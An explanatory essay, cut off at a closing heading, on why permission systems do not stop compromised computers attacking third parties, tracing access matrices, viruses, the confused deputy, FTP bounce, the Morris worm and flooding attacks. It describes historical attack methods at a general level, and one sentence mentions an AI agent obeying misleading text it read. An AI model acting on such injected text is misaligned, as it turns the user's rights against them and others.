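# Computers used to attack other machines: why permission systems do not prevent it

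## What a permission system checks and what it leaves out

A permission system, also called access control, is the part of a computer that decides which program or user may do what to which resource. It stops one user of a shared machine from opening another's files, and it stops a game from replacing the operating system. It does much less to protect people who use other machines. Anyone who takes over a networked computer can use it to attack those machines, and the permission system will usually let the traffic leave because its rules let almost any program connect to them.

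An outward attack is an attack from one machine on systems that belong to third parties, meaning people or organisations that neither own nor use the attacking machine and never agreed to deal with it.

### Principals, resources and rights

Every request to a permission system involves a principal (the user, program or service in whose name the request comes), a resource such as a file, and an operation such as reading. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged these in a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and in each cell the rights that the principal holds over the resource. Lampson's own words for the rows and columns were "domains" and "objects". For a small company's web server the table might look like this:

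| | Public web pages | Password file | Anna's documents | Device drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | read, write | read, write | read, write | install, remove |
| Anna, an employee | read, write | none | read, write | none |
| Web server account | read | none | none | none |

If a program running under the web server account tries to write to Anna's documents, the system checks the cell in the account's row and the documents' column, finds no "write" there and refuses. If A is the matrix, the system lets principal p perform operation o on resource r exactly when o is in A[p, r]. Real systems seldom store the whole matrix, since most of its cells are empty. They store each column with its resource, as an access control list, or each row with its principal.

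For outward attacks, the choice of columns in the access matrix matters more than the rules for filling in the cells. Lampson defined objects as "the things in the system which have to be protected" and gave processes, files and terminals among his examples. He wrote that the original purpose of protection was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, whether by destroying their data, copying it, or using up the disk space and processor time they needed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sorts security violations in much the same way, into unauthorised release, modification and denial of use. All three concern information stored in the computer. The tutorial describes protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door, and the objects inside these walls are all on the machine.

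### A web server under someone else's direction

Suppose the company runs Apache, a widely used web server program, on Linux. Apache normally starts with full administrator rights, then answers visitors under a separate account that has very few. The documentation for *mod_unixd*, the Apache component that makes this switch, says the account should not have access to files not meant for the outside world or be able to run code not meant for web requests, but it does not mention outgoing connections.

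An attacker now finds a flaw in the company's shop page and sends a request that makes the web server process run the attacker's instructions. The process is then a compromised system, because someone other than its owner directs it, and it still has the same access rights.

The attacker's first moves may well fail. The process cannot read the password file, because its account has no right to the file and bypassing file permissions requires a special privilege. Loading a driver into the kernel, the core of the operating system, requires another privilege. The process also cannot kill other users' programs, rewrite the machine's firewall rules, or build raw network packets, which would let it forge the sender's address. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page lists 41 such privileges, which Linux created by splitting up the powers of the once all-powerful administrator account.

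None of the 41 privileges covers opening an ordinary outgoing connection, so the process can look up the address of a stranger's server, connect to it, send it any data, and repeat this thousands of times. A program needs one of these privileges to accept connections on port 80 of its own machine, the numbered entrance that web servers traditionally use, but not to connect to port 80 on someone else's machine.

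To open a connection to a target, the attacker's code obtains a socket, the software endpoint of a connection, and issues the "connect" call with the target's network address and port. According to the Linux manual's *connect(2)* page, few things on the local machine can make that call fail for lack of permission. It can fail because of a local firewall rule or a policy in SELinux, an additional layer of rules that some Linux systems use. It can also fail if the code tries to address every machine on the local network at once without first setting a flag. On many ordinary installations, none of these blocks the connection, so the kernel sends the first packet and the networks in between carry it to the target.

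When the connection request reaches the target, a different owner's system handles it. If no program is listening on the requested port, the attacker's code gets the error "connection refused", which despite its name reports the state of the target machine and has nothing to do with local permissions. A public web server accepts the connection because it is set up to serve anyone. The attacker's code can then send the same sort of malformed request that was used to take over the company's machine. Whether the break-in succeeds depends on the target's software, passwords and access matrix. These are the only checks along the way that could protect the target, and only its owner controls them.

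A connection to another program on the same computer can be subject to a stricter check. Linux programs often reach a local database through a socket that has a file name. According to the Linux manual, connecting to such a socket requires write permission on the socket file, so the local database has a place in the matrix.

Lampson had already described this division of labour in the abstract. Before introducing the matrix, he sketched a simpler system in which processes share nothing and interact only through messages, which any process may send to any other. The system attaches the sender's true name to each message, and the receiver checks the name and ignores whatever it does not want. A runaway process in such a system, he wrote, "cannot do any damage", though it can waste resources. That conclusion holds only if receivers never make mistakes and nobody can forge a sender's name, and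 the internet guarantees neither condition.

### Four reasons for the gap

Four separate things keep the local permission system from protecting the target, and a remedy for one of them leaves the others in place.

The local matrix has no columns for strangers' machines. An administrator could in principle add one for each machine, but the older and still common form of internet address alone allows about 4.3 billion, and filling in the cells would be harder than adding the columns. Under Lampson's rules, whoever holds the "owner" right over a resource can give others rights to it. But the owner of a distant server has no row in the company's matrix and cannot enter a refusal there. The local administrator would have to guess what each stranger permits, and the company would bear little of the harm if the guess was wrong.

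The right that the attacker needs, to open outgoing connections, is also an ordinary one. Web servers use it to fetch software updates, confirm payments with a bank, query databases on other machines and send mail. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should run with the smallest set of rights its job requires. This removes network access from programs that have no use for it, but not from those that need it. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems deny access by default and grant it only for a stated reason. Linux roughly follows that advice for a user's private files, but it usually allows outgoing connections by default.

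Even a system that examined every connection would check only the operation, not its purpose. A connection that settles a customer's payment and one that begins a break-in reach the kernel as the same call with the same kinds of values. Saltzer and Schroeder called for complete mediation, a check of every access to every object. A machine could meet that standard and still correctly grant each hostile connection under its rules. The harm comes from the data sent over the connection and from what the target's software does with it.

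A compromised program keeps its rights, because the system checks the account the program runs under, and a takeover can happen without a new login or a change of account. *Managing Confined Services* (Jahoda, Krátký and Ančincová), a guide for administrators of Red Hat's version of Linux, points out that under ordinary Linux permissions every program inherits all the rights of the user who runs it. This holds whether the program is now directed by a person at a keyboard, a self-spreading program, or a misleading text that an AI agent (a language model connected to tools such as a command line) has read and followed.

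### A setting that does restrict outgoing connections

Some Linux systems address outward attacks directly through SELinux, which the US National Security Agency created. SELinux applies a second set of rules after the ordinary permission check has passed. It labels each process and resource with a type and allows only the combinations that a rule explicitly permits. The manual page for Ubuntu's *httpd_selinux* package describes a switch that stops a web server's scripts from connecting out to the network. The stated reason is to prevent an intruder from breaking into the web server and "attacking other machines". On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SELinux is on by default, and the switch blocks outgoing connections unless an administrator changes it.

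Many administrators have to change the network setting because their scripts need network access. Narrower settings cover sending mail and reaching databases, but the general one lets scripts connect to any port on any machine.

Even in the blocked setting, Apache could still connect out on ports 80 and 443, which public websites use. Brown reported this to Red Hat in November 2014 in *Httpd policy allows tcp_connect on 80:443 by default*. During a graceful restart, Apache connects to itself to wake its idle worker processes. SELinux rules could specify a port but not a machine's address, so allowing Apache to reach itself also allowed it to reach any website. Daniel Walsh, who also wrote the manual page with the warning about intruders, replied that he had tried over the years to get addresses into the rules, but the code had never materialised. He would have preferred to leave off the exception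 for these ports, but the Apache maintainers had complained of breakage. Red Hat closed the report in October 2017 without a fix. By then, a newer Apache in Fedora, the community version of the same system, no longer needed the exception.

### Outward attack, data theft and privilege gain

An intruder on a web server can do several kinds of harm. Data theft means copying information from the machine or the databases behind it, which harms the owner and the people whom the data concern. Privilege escalation means gaining rights on the same machine that the intruder's program did not have before, as when code running under the web server account acquires the administrator's powers. An outward attack, which uses the server to attack other machines, requires neither. *Secure Web Servers* (2008), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several of these threats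 separately: the compromise of sensitive information, unauthorised access to other parts of the organisation's own network, and attacks on "external entities" from the compromised machine. Yet the access matrix it tells administrators to draw up covers the folders and files in the web server's own directory.

A permission system can prevent some kinds of harm better than others. A file worth stealing has a column in the access matrix, so the system can refuse to let an intruder read it. To gain privileges, the intruder has to defeat a local check, typically by exploiting a software flaw, and an owner who repairs such flaws promptly can often prevent this. To attack another machine, the intruder uses a right that the program already has.

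In practice intruders combine methods. An intruder who gains administrator powers can forge sender addresses, and may use stolen passwords to log in to accounts on other organisations' machines. NIST also describes an indirect attack on outsiders, in which the intruder plants malicious content on the compromised website to exploit flaws in visitors' browsers. Local permissions do help protect visitors in this case, because an account that can only read the site's pages cannot alter the stored copies.

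### What permissions do achieve

Permissions make it harder to compromise a machine in the first place. Before attackers can use a machine against others, they have to get past its passwords and the limits on what code its web server may run. Each machine they fail to compromise is one fewer source of attacks on others.

Permission systems also limit damage to the computer they run on. According to its manual, Linux splits up the administrator's powers so that a compromised program has less power "to do damage to the system" than one with full rights. SELinux adds further restrictions. As Jahoda and colleagues explain, a web server under its default rules cannot read files in users' home directories, and it cannot write to ordinary web pages even where the standard file permissions would let it.

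Outsiders also benefit, though less directly. A firewall rule or SELinux policy that restricts outgoing traffic is a setting on the machine, so it works only as long as the intruder cannot change it. The web server account lacks the privilege to change the firewall, so an intruder confined to that account has to work within the owner's rules for outgoing traffic. An intruder who becomes administrator can delete those rules.

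## Shared computers, viruses and the first network break-ins, 1973 to 1995

A time-shared computer of the 1970s divided its processor among many people, who worked at separate terminals and kept their files on the same disks. Its designers worried mainly about what users might do to one another's data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, thought designers already knew well enough how to prevent unauthorised access, and wrote about a harm that remained even when they prevented it.

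### Lampson's confinement problem

Suppose a company runs another firm's payroll program on the shared machine. The permission system can block the program from all the company's files except the salary file, which it needs to do its job. The program could then pass the salaries on to the firm that wrote it. Lampson observed that such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that calculates wrongly leaves wrong answers as evidence. He called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

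The most obvious leaks use storage channels, which are places where the confined program can write and another program can read. The payroll program might save the salaries in its owner's directory, or send them as a message to a process that its owner controls. It can also leak them without writing anything, because many systems don't let one program open a file for writing while another is reading it. The payroll program can hold a file open for reading to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, while a second program detects each signal by repeatedly trying to open the same file for writing.

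The bill for using the program is a legitimate channel. The program's owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode data in the amounts. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the way a busy program slows the machine for everyone else. A program can vary how much it computes and uses the disk to send a faint signal to anyone who measures the machine's performance.

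The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposed a rule he called transitivity, under which the system must also confine any program that the confined program calls and the customer does not trust. The customer has to trust the operating system. Lampson added that the customer must determine everything the program puts into bills and covert channels, much as a purchase order fixes the price before the supplier sends an invoice. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow it unreasonably.

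Lampson wanted confinement to protect the customer's data, but it would also protect third parties. If the transitivity rule extended across a network, a confined program could exchange messages only with programs that the customer trusted or that were also confined. A stranger's server is neither, so the program could not attack it or communicate with it for legitimate purposes. Lampson warned that a program that works when free may not work when confined, and a web server certainly would not, because it has to answer strangers. His rule for bills is a partial solution, since a customer can dictate the exact text of a payment order before the program sends it. But nobody can dictate a web server's answer to every possible request without doing the server's work themselves.

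### Cohen's virus experiments

As a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, Fred Cohen studied what happens when people run programs they get from others. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to carry a copy of it, possibly a changed one. In his simplest example, the virus sits at the front of the infected program. When someone starts that program, the virus runs first and infects one more program, and then the original program runs as usual.

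In November 1983, with the administrators' consent, Cohen tested a virus on a VAX 11/750, a shared machine running the Unix operating system. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he hid the virus in vd, a new program that drew the structure of the file system, and introduced vd to users on the system's bulletin board. He carried out the infections by hand and did no damage. In each of five trials he gained every right on the system in under an hour. The fastest took less than five minutes, and the average was under thirty. Even people who knew about the attack ended up with infected files. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments.

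Cohen and others then wrote viruses for several more systems, though he obtained takeover times from a live virus only on the first.

| System | Time to write the virus | Time per infection | Time to gain all rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix on a VAX, five trials | 8 hours | 0.5 seconds | under 5 to 60 minutes |
| Univac 1108 with Bell-LaPadula rules | 18 hours | 20 seconds | not measured |
| Unix, in the command language | 15 minutes | 2 seconds | not measured |
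| VMS, in the command language | 30 minutes | 2 seconds | not measured |
| Home and office computers, in Basic | 4 hours | 10 seconds | not measured |

The Univac test of July 1984 mattered most for theory, because the machine followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for protecting military secrets. The model assigns a security level to every user and file. Users may not read anything above their own level or write anything below it, so secrets cannot flow downwards. A virus can still spread upwards, because a user at a higher level may run an infected program written by a user at a lower level, and the virus then infects programs at the higher level. Cohen showed this to about ten administrators, programmers and security officers on a dedicated machine with only test accounts. The demonstration proved that a virus could cross levels without any software bug, but it did not show how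 fast one would spread in daily use.

To estimate how fast a virus could spread, Cohen measured how people shared programs on Unix machines. On one of the two systems he tabulated, a virus in one of the five system accounts would have reached 160 users on average, within about a minute of their logging in. From an ordinary user's account, it would have reached 24 users in about ten hours. A few users accounted for most of the sharing. Administrators increased the risk by trying new programs as soon as someone announced them, and Cohen suggested that they use separate accounts for everyday work.

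The virus broke no rule of the permission system. If Anna runs vd, the system gives it her rights, as it does with any program she starts. Her row in the access matrix lets her change her own programs, so the virus can infect one of them. When a colleague runs that program, it has the colleague's rights and infects the colleague's files. Eventually an administrator runs an infected program, and the virus gains the administrator's rights over everything. At each step, the system checks the request against the row of the person running the program and correctly allows it. Cohen wrote in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that a virus acts as a surrogate for the user, and that the services it requests "are legitimate in legitimate uses".

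Cohen traced the spread of viruses to three properties of ordinary systems: users share information, recipients can pass it on, and a computer can treat any data as a program. Removing sharing stops a virus at the boundary, but also prevents users from benefiting from other people's work. Limiting how information is passed on is less restrictive. In one scheme Cohen considered, the system counts how many times information has changed hands and refuses to use it beyond a set number. However, he showed that enforcing such limits precisely was computationally intractable, and that imprecise versions tended to make a system less usable over time. He considered isolation the only provably safe policy.

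### Why no program can detect every virus

If prevention costs so much, people might prefer to let programs circulate and remove the viruses. Cohen argued that no checking program can recognise every virus without error. Suppose that a checker D exists which examines any program P and always answers correctly, so that D(P) is true exactly when P is a virus. Someone could then write a program C that runs D on C itself and behaves as follows:

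- If D(C) is true, C infects nothing.
- If D(C) is false, C infects another program.

If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects another program and so is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption, so no such checker can exist.

The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses is still possible. Cohen pointed out that a simple check can catch any particular virus, for example by looking for a distinctive first line, but the virus's author can defeat the check by changing that line. He thought rare events, such as one user's work suddenly affecting many other people's files, might serve as a warning. An attacker who knew the threshold for a warning could stay below it, but this would slow the virus down.

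Detecting viruses by watching what programs do, rather than by examining their code, has a similar problem. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a runnable program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Whether that is harmful depends on the text it receives, so the checker would again have to judge a program by its code.

### The confused deputy

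Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an attack that used only the ordinary input of an honest program, whereas a virus has to get its own code onto the machine. The attack happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy called his account "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file for it to write debugging information to. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT in the same directory. Customers had no right to write there, so Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

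SYSX also held BILL, the file that stored billing information. A customer who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

The customer did not have permission to change BILL, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on a file the customer had chosen. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file.

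The obvious fixes did not solve the problem. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people might have a legitimate reason to send it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and some of those did not concern files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

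Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write the statistics. To choose a file for the debugging output, the customer would have to give the compiler a capability for that file instead of its name. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for that file, so the attack would fail before the compiler did anything. Hardy had worried that capabilities would fill up the machine's storage, but he reported that systems built on them were usually smaller because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

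Capabilities would do less to stop an intruder who has taken over a web server. If the server holds a capability to connect to any address, the intruder's code can use it. Hardy's customer exploited a program that used its own right to open a file the customer had chosen. Here, the code that chooses the target already holds the right to connect to it.

Narrower capabilities help in some cases. If the server needs to reach only a bank and a source of software updates, its owner can give it just those two capabilities, and an intruder can connect to nothing else. This amounts to an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused. An allowlist does not work for a mail server or a web browser, which has to contact addresses its owner cannot list in advance. The targets could issue the capabilities themselves, but a public website would have to give one to everybody,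 including attackers.

### A file server that connects where it is told

The same confusion arose on the internet in FTP, the File Transfer Protocol, which people used to copy files between machines. A transfer takes two connections, one for commands and one for data. The user's program, called the client, sends a PORT command containing a network address and port number, and the server opens the data connection to that address. CERT (1998), a US centre for coordinating responses to computer emergencies, explained in a guide to the FTP bounce attack that the protocol allowed the client to give any address.

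An attacker could therefore make a stranger's FTP server connect to any machine the attacker chose. By trying one port after another, the attacker could find out which services the target ran, and all the connections would come from the FTP server's address. The attacker could also upload a file of commands to the FTP server and have the server send them to the target. In Hardy's terms, the server was the deputy, and PORT let a user choose which machine the server would use its right to connect to. The attacker didn't need to break into the server or have a privileged account on it.

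The feature had a legitimate use, which was to let a client have two FTP servers transfer a file directly between them, according to Bernstein, a mathematician who writes internet server software. He also called it "connection laundering" from the point of view of the server that makes the connection. A 1989 internet standard required every FTP server to support PASV, the other command needed for such transfers.

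*The FTP Bounce Attack* (Hobbit, 1995), posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq, showed how to use the technique to get round electronic export restrictions. If a server released files only to addresses in one country, an outsider could direct another server in that country to receive them. Hobbit, a pseudonymous author of server software, chose this example to get readers' attention because interest in fixing the problem seemed "low to nonexistent".

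A simple fix was to make the server refuse to open a data connection to any machine except the one that had sent the command. Bernstein dates the first servers with this restriction to early 1995. CERT (1997) recommended wu-ftpd, a free server program that included it. According to CERT's advisory, some vendors still followed the standard strictly and allowed connections to third parties, while many let each site choose. The fix relied on an unusual feature of FTP, which is that the client's own address is nearly always the right destination. It also restricted only what clients could request, so an intruder who took over the server program could still connect to any address.

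### The intruder in the Berkeley laboratory

By the time Hardy published his article, Stoll, an astronomer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, had spent most of a year watching an intruder use the laboratory's computers to attack other people's. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory discovered the intruder in August 1986, when an accounting program would not balance because someone had added an account with no billing address. Soon afterwards, the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the Center's computers.

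The laboratory did no classified work and, like many academic institutions, had assumed that nobody would be interested in it. The intruder exploited a flaw in a text editor to become system manager, but he mainly used the laboratory's connections to reach Milnet, an unclassified American military network. Over ten months, Stoll and his colleagues watched him try to break into about 450 computers and get into more than 30.

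His methods were crude. He tried account names such as "guest" and "system" with common passwords. About half of the 450 machines were unavailable. Of the 220 he tried, 82 percent rejected the names and passwords, and 8 percent revealed some information about the system but did not let him in. On another 5 percent, managers had blocked all connections from the laboratory. He got some access to the remaining 5 percent, including full manager's rights on 2 percent. That 5 percent is only about eleven machines, so he presumably entered others by different routes, such as using passwords he found in people's files and email.

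The laboratory left its machines open to the intruder so it could trace him, and printed out everything he typed. When he seemed about to enter a sensitive computer, the staff could add electrical noise to his line to mimic a bad connection. This was an improvised form of egress control, meaning any rule on what traffic may leave a machine or network, and it required a person to watch him. The staff also warned the managers of the machines he attacked. Few managers noticed him on their own; only five sites contacted the laboratory after detecting an attempt.

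Stoll asked, "By remaining open, were we not a party to his attacks elsewhere", and wondered whether the laboratory might be legally responsible for the damage. He argued that shutting the intruder out of Berkeley would hardly have kept him off Milnet and would have ended the trace. Later events support his point about Milnet. The trail led through a defence contractor in Virginia, whose local network let any user dial out through its modems. Stoll's team found hundreds of short calls across the United States in the contractor's telephone records. After the team alerted it, the contractor restricted who could dial out, and the short calls stopped. The intruder then reached Berkeley by other links, including one through the University of Bremen in West Germany, where he had also made himself system manager.

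### The Morris worm

Stoll's intruder attacked one machine at a time. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began attacking machines automatically. Spafford (1991) classified it as a worm in *The Internet Worm Incident*. A worm runs by itself and copies itself from machine to machine, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program. Morris's program could infect only Sun 3 machines and VAX machines running versions of Berkeley Unix, but the research internet had many of both.

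The worm had several ways into a machine:

- **Mail.** The sendmail program, which handled electronic mail, had a debugging option that accepted a list of commands in place of a recipient's address. Many sites had left it switched on.
- **The finger service.** This program answered questions about a machine's users and set aside 512 bytes of memory for each question. The worm sent 536 bytes. On a VAX the surplus overwrote the address at which the program was due to continue, so that it ran the worm's instructions.
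- **Passwords.** Any program could read the file of encrypted passwords. The worm encrypted likely guesses, such as people's names, a built-in list of 432 words and the machine's own dictionary, and looked for matches. It then tried the passwords on the same people's accounts elsewhere.
- **Trusted hosts.** Berkeley Unix let administrators and users list other machines from which it would accept logins without a password.

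If machine B lists machine A as a trusted host and accepts Anna's logins from it, anyone who can act as Anna on A can also act as her on B. The worm read the list of trusted hosts on each infected machine to find others that might accept logins from it, since sites often set up trust in both directions. Then it ran rsh, the standard program for giving commands to a remote machine. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains that the receiving machine accepted the user's name only if the request came from a reserved port, which only the administrator's account could open. This did not stop the worm, because rsh had permission to open such a port and did so for any user who ran it. Eichin and Rochlis identified the flaw as trusting a machine, which left a user's account open to attack even when the user was away.

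Once inside, the worm used a 99-line program to fetch the rest of itself from the machine that had sent it. It searched public configuration files and the machine's current connections for more targets, then tried each method on a target until one worked. None of this required administrator rights. Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm "almost never broke in as root", the Unix name for the administrator, and that it did not look for privileged users. When it entered through the finger service, it ran under an account called "nobody".

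GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited reports (1989) that the worm had infected up to 6,000 of more than 60,000 computers, while Spafford put the share below 5 percent. The worm destroyed no data, but it slowed many machines to a standstill by infecting them repeatedly. Each copy was supposed to check for others and stop if it found one, but the check was faulty, and one copy in seven skipped it. The worm also tried to infect sites without the vulnerable software. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours, all of which failed.

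Disconnecting a site from the network stopped the worm there, but shutting off only the mail left the worm other ways in and delayed the messages that explained how to fix the flaws. Programmers at Berkeley, Purdue, MIT and elsewhere worked out repairs within about a day. They also improvised ways to stop the worm from assembling itself on a new machine, such as renaming the compiler or creating a directory named "sh" where the worm tried to put a file of that name. After another break-in later that November, the US Defense Department's research agency founded CERT to coordinate the response to such emergencies.

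### Firewalls that faced inward

Around the same time, organisations began to install firewalls, which were computers or routers at the edge of a network with rules on which traffic could pass. A typical early firewall blocked most incoming connections, except to a few services such as mail, but let people inside connect to almost anything. Such a firewall would have protected the finger service and remote logins on the machines behind it from the 1988 worm. It would have done little to stop an infected machine inside from attacking the rest of the internet.

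The way the internet was run encouraged this. No organisation was in charge of the whole network. GAO reported that the internet's founders had left security to the sites that owned the computers, which they considered best placed to choose the right level for their own systems. Sites had less reason to restrict outgoing connections than to block incoming attacks, because outgoing restrictions inconvenienced their own researchers to protect other people's computers.

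Sites also seldom had a financial reason to notice outgoing attacks. The Virginia contractor's telephone bills listed the calls the intruder made through its modems, but the contractor acted only after Stoll's team warned it. Internet use, by contrast, was generally free to people doing government-sponsored research, so a site whose machines attacked others over the internet might learn of the problem only if a victim complained, and Stoll found that victims rarely did.

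Firewalls allowed outgoing connections so commonly that people adapted other software to rely on them. When an FTP client uses the PORT command, the server has to open the data connection to the client, and a firewall that refuses connections from outside will block it. With PASV, the client opens both the control and data connections, so the transfer works. A worm on the client's machine could also connect out through the same firewall.

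## Flooding attacks and filters on forged addresses, from 1996

Stoll's intruder and the Morris worm both needed a weakness on the target, such as a guessable password or a flaw in its mail program. An owner who chose good passwords and repaired the flaws was fairly safe from them. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable, usually by flooding it with traffic, and it works on well-kept machines too. The attacker sends a public server more ordinary requests than it can answer. When such floods became common in the late 1990s, owners found that their own security helped little and that the best remedies depended on people they did not know.

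### The attack on Panix

On Friday 6 September 1996, Alexis Rosen, co-owner of the New York internet provider Panix, learned from an automatic email that his mail servers were down. According to Time's *Panix Attack*, 6,000 customers could not receive email because someone was sending Panix 210 connection requests a second. Such a request can be as small as 40 bytes, so two or three telephone modems of the day could have carried the flood.

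So little traffic could do so much damage because of the way connections begin under TCP, the protocol that carries mail and web pages. Eddy, a writer on network security at Verizon Federal Network Systems, traces the weakness to TCP's opening handshake:

1. The client sends a request, called a SYN packet, which carries the client's address as its sender.
2. The server sets aside memory for the connection and sends a reply to that address.
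3. The client answers the reply, which proves that it can receive packets at the address it gave.

The attacker put false sender addresses on the requests. The server replied to those addresses, where nobody was expecting a reply, so the third packet never came and the server kept the memory reserved until the connection timed out. Enough unfinished connections left no room for customers to connect. A firewall could not help much, as Rosen explained in *Understanding and Defending Against SYN Attacks*, because a public mail server has to accept requests from strangers. Blocking the senders did not work either, because the false addresses kept changing.

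Freedman (1996), in *SYN floods*, a message to the mailing list of North American network operators, described a temporary fix at Panix. For a while the attacker gave every request the same sequence number, so Panix's helpers altered the operating system to discard requests with that number. Freedman also reported trouble tracing the attacker. When the sender address is false, investigators have to ask each network in turn where the packets entered it. Panix bought its connections from two large providers, MCI and Sprint. MCI helped, but Sprint said it had no time or energy for the search. Sprint agreed to help within days, according to a message that Rosen quoted in *SYN attack makes NandO Times as well* (1996), but by then the attacks were too short to trace.

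*Hacker Exposes Weakness of Net Construction*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, warned that Panix might not survive. Panix survived, and Freedman later insisted that the attack had never shut the company down. Metzger (1996) wrote in *New Denial of Service Attack on Panix* that by 17 September changes to the operating systems had made the flood less effective and the attacks had subsided.

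Those changes made servers harder to overwhelm but did not stop attackers from sending forged packets. In an earlier message, also titled *SYN floods*, Metzger (1996) had asked the large providers to accept packets from a customer only if they carried that customer's own network number. Rosen told the Associated Press that until everyone filtered this way, the attack could "continue unabated".

Providers had little reason to notice what their own customers sent. In a reply to Ferguson's *Cracker Attack Paralyzes Panix* (1996), Stephen Balbach of the provider ClarkNet admitted that intruders had twice in six months used ClarkNet's system to flood other providers. The floods filled the victims' lines, which carried about 1.5 megabits a second, but used perhaps 15 percent of ClarkNet's 10-megabit line, and its staff saw only normal traffic.

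### A rule for the provider's router

Operating systems commonly let only privileged programs forge sender addresses, but anyone who owns a computer can give themselves every privilege on it. A check on forged addresses therefore has to run somewhere the attacker does not control. Two months after the Panix attack, Ferguson and Senie (1996) circulated a draft of *Network Ingress Filtering*, which put the check on the provider's router. The internet's standards body published it for information only in January 1998, then issued a revised version in May 2000 as Best Current Practice 38, a recommendation that providers do not have to follow.

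The measure is now usually called source-address validation. A network checks that packets leaving it carry a sender address that belongs there. In Ferguson and Senie's example, a customer has the 256 addresses from 204.69.207.0 to 204.69.207.255. The provider's router examines each packet where the customer's traffic enters the provider's network, forwards it if the sender address begins with 204.69.207, and drops it otherwise.

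This rule avoids several problems that keep a local permission system from protecting strangers. The provider already knows which addresses the customer has, so it does not need a permission entry for the target or to judge what the packet is for. An intruder who becomes administrator of the customer's machine still cannot switch off a filter on the provider's router.

The check works best close to the sender. A network in the middle of the internet carries packets from thousands of others, and its operators cannot easily tell which addresses should arrive on which link. Ferguson and Senie considered an automatic test, in which a router accepts a packet only if it would send a reply back over the same link, but rejected it because traffic between two points often takes different routes in each direction. Even near the sender, a strict filter can drop legitimate packets. A company with two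 providers may send a packet through one with an address from the other, and travelling computers that kept their home address needed a new technique to get past the filters.

An attacker behind the filter in the example can still forge any of the customer's other 255 addresses, although the victim then knows which network to complain to or block. As Ferguson and Senie stated, the filter also does "absolutely nothing" about floods that carry true addresses.

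### Floods from hijacked machines

An attacker who uses other people's computers has less need to forge addresses, because a real address leads only to another victim. On 17 August 1999, at least 227 hijacked machines began flooding a single computer at the University of Minnesota, making the university's network unusable for more than two days. Dittrich (1999) analysed the program used in the flood in *The DoS Project's "trinoo" distributed denial of service attack tool*. Of the 227 machines, 114 belonged to sites on Internet2, a fast network for American universities and research. USENIX's *Anatomy of Setting up a DoS Network* puts the whole attack network at 2,200 systems.

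A Trinoo attacker logged in to a few "masters", each of which passed the target's address to many "daemons", the programs that did the flooding. By default, a daemon sent 1,000-byte packets to random ports on the target for two minutes. The intruders had broken into the machines that ran the daemons through known software flaws, and had automated most of the installation. They placed some masters on internet providers' main name servers, which look up internet addresses for customers. Heavy traffic there hid the commands, and Dittrich noted that owners would hesitate to disconnect such important machines even after complaints.

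The daemons did not forge their addresses, according to GIAC, a body that certifies security specialists, so source-address validation would not have blocked any of their packets. The real addresses let the university's defenders identify the machines and contact their owners, but the attacker replaced the machines with new ones.

The permission systems on the hijacked machines did little to prevent the flooding itself. In November 1999, CERT gathered thirty experts to discuss the new tools. Their report, *Results of the Distributed-Systems Intruder Tools Workshop* (CERT Coordination Center, 1999), observed that some versions of the daemon needed no administrator rights to launch an attack. Masters often ran as ordinary user programs. The intruders usually had administrator rights, which they used to install software that hid the daemons.

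The workshop told managers that a site could do "essentially nothing" to avoid becoming the victim of a coordinated flood, and that the damage would depend on the security of other sites. It also warned that a company whose neglected machines took part in an attack might share liability for the harm.

Three months later, from 7 to 12 February 2000, floods hit several of the largest commercial websites, including Yahoo, Amazon and eBay. *DDoS attack tool timeline*, which Dittrich wrote for USENIX, shows that warnings had been public since November. In January, a flood in Seattle had affected as many as 70 percent of internet users around Puget Sound. Dittrich thought it unfair to say that the government had failed to warn the websites. But a warning was more useful to the owners of hijacked machines than to the targets. In late December, a scan of the University of Washington's network had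 found three machines running a similar program, and two providers traced their connections to more than a hundred others.

### Reflection and amplification

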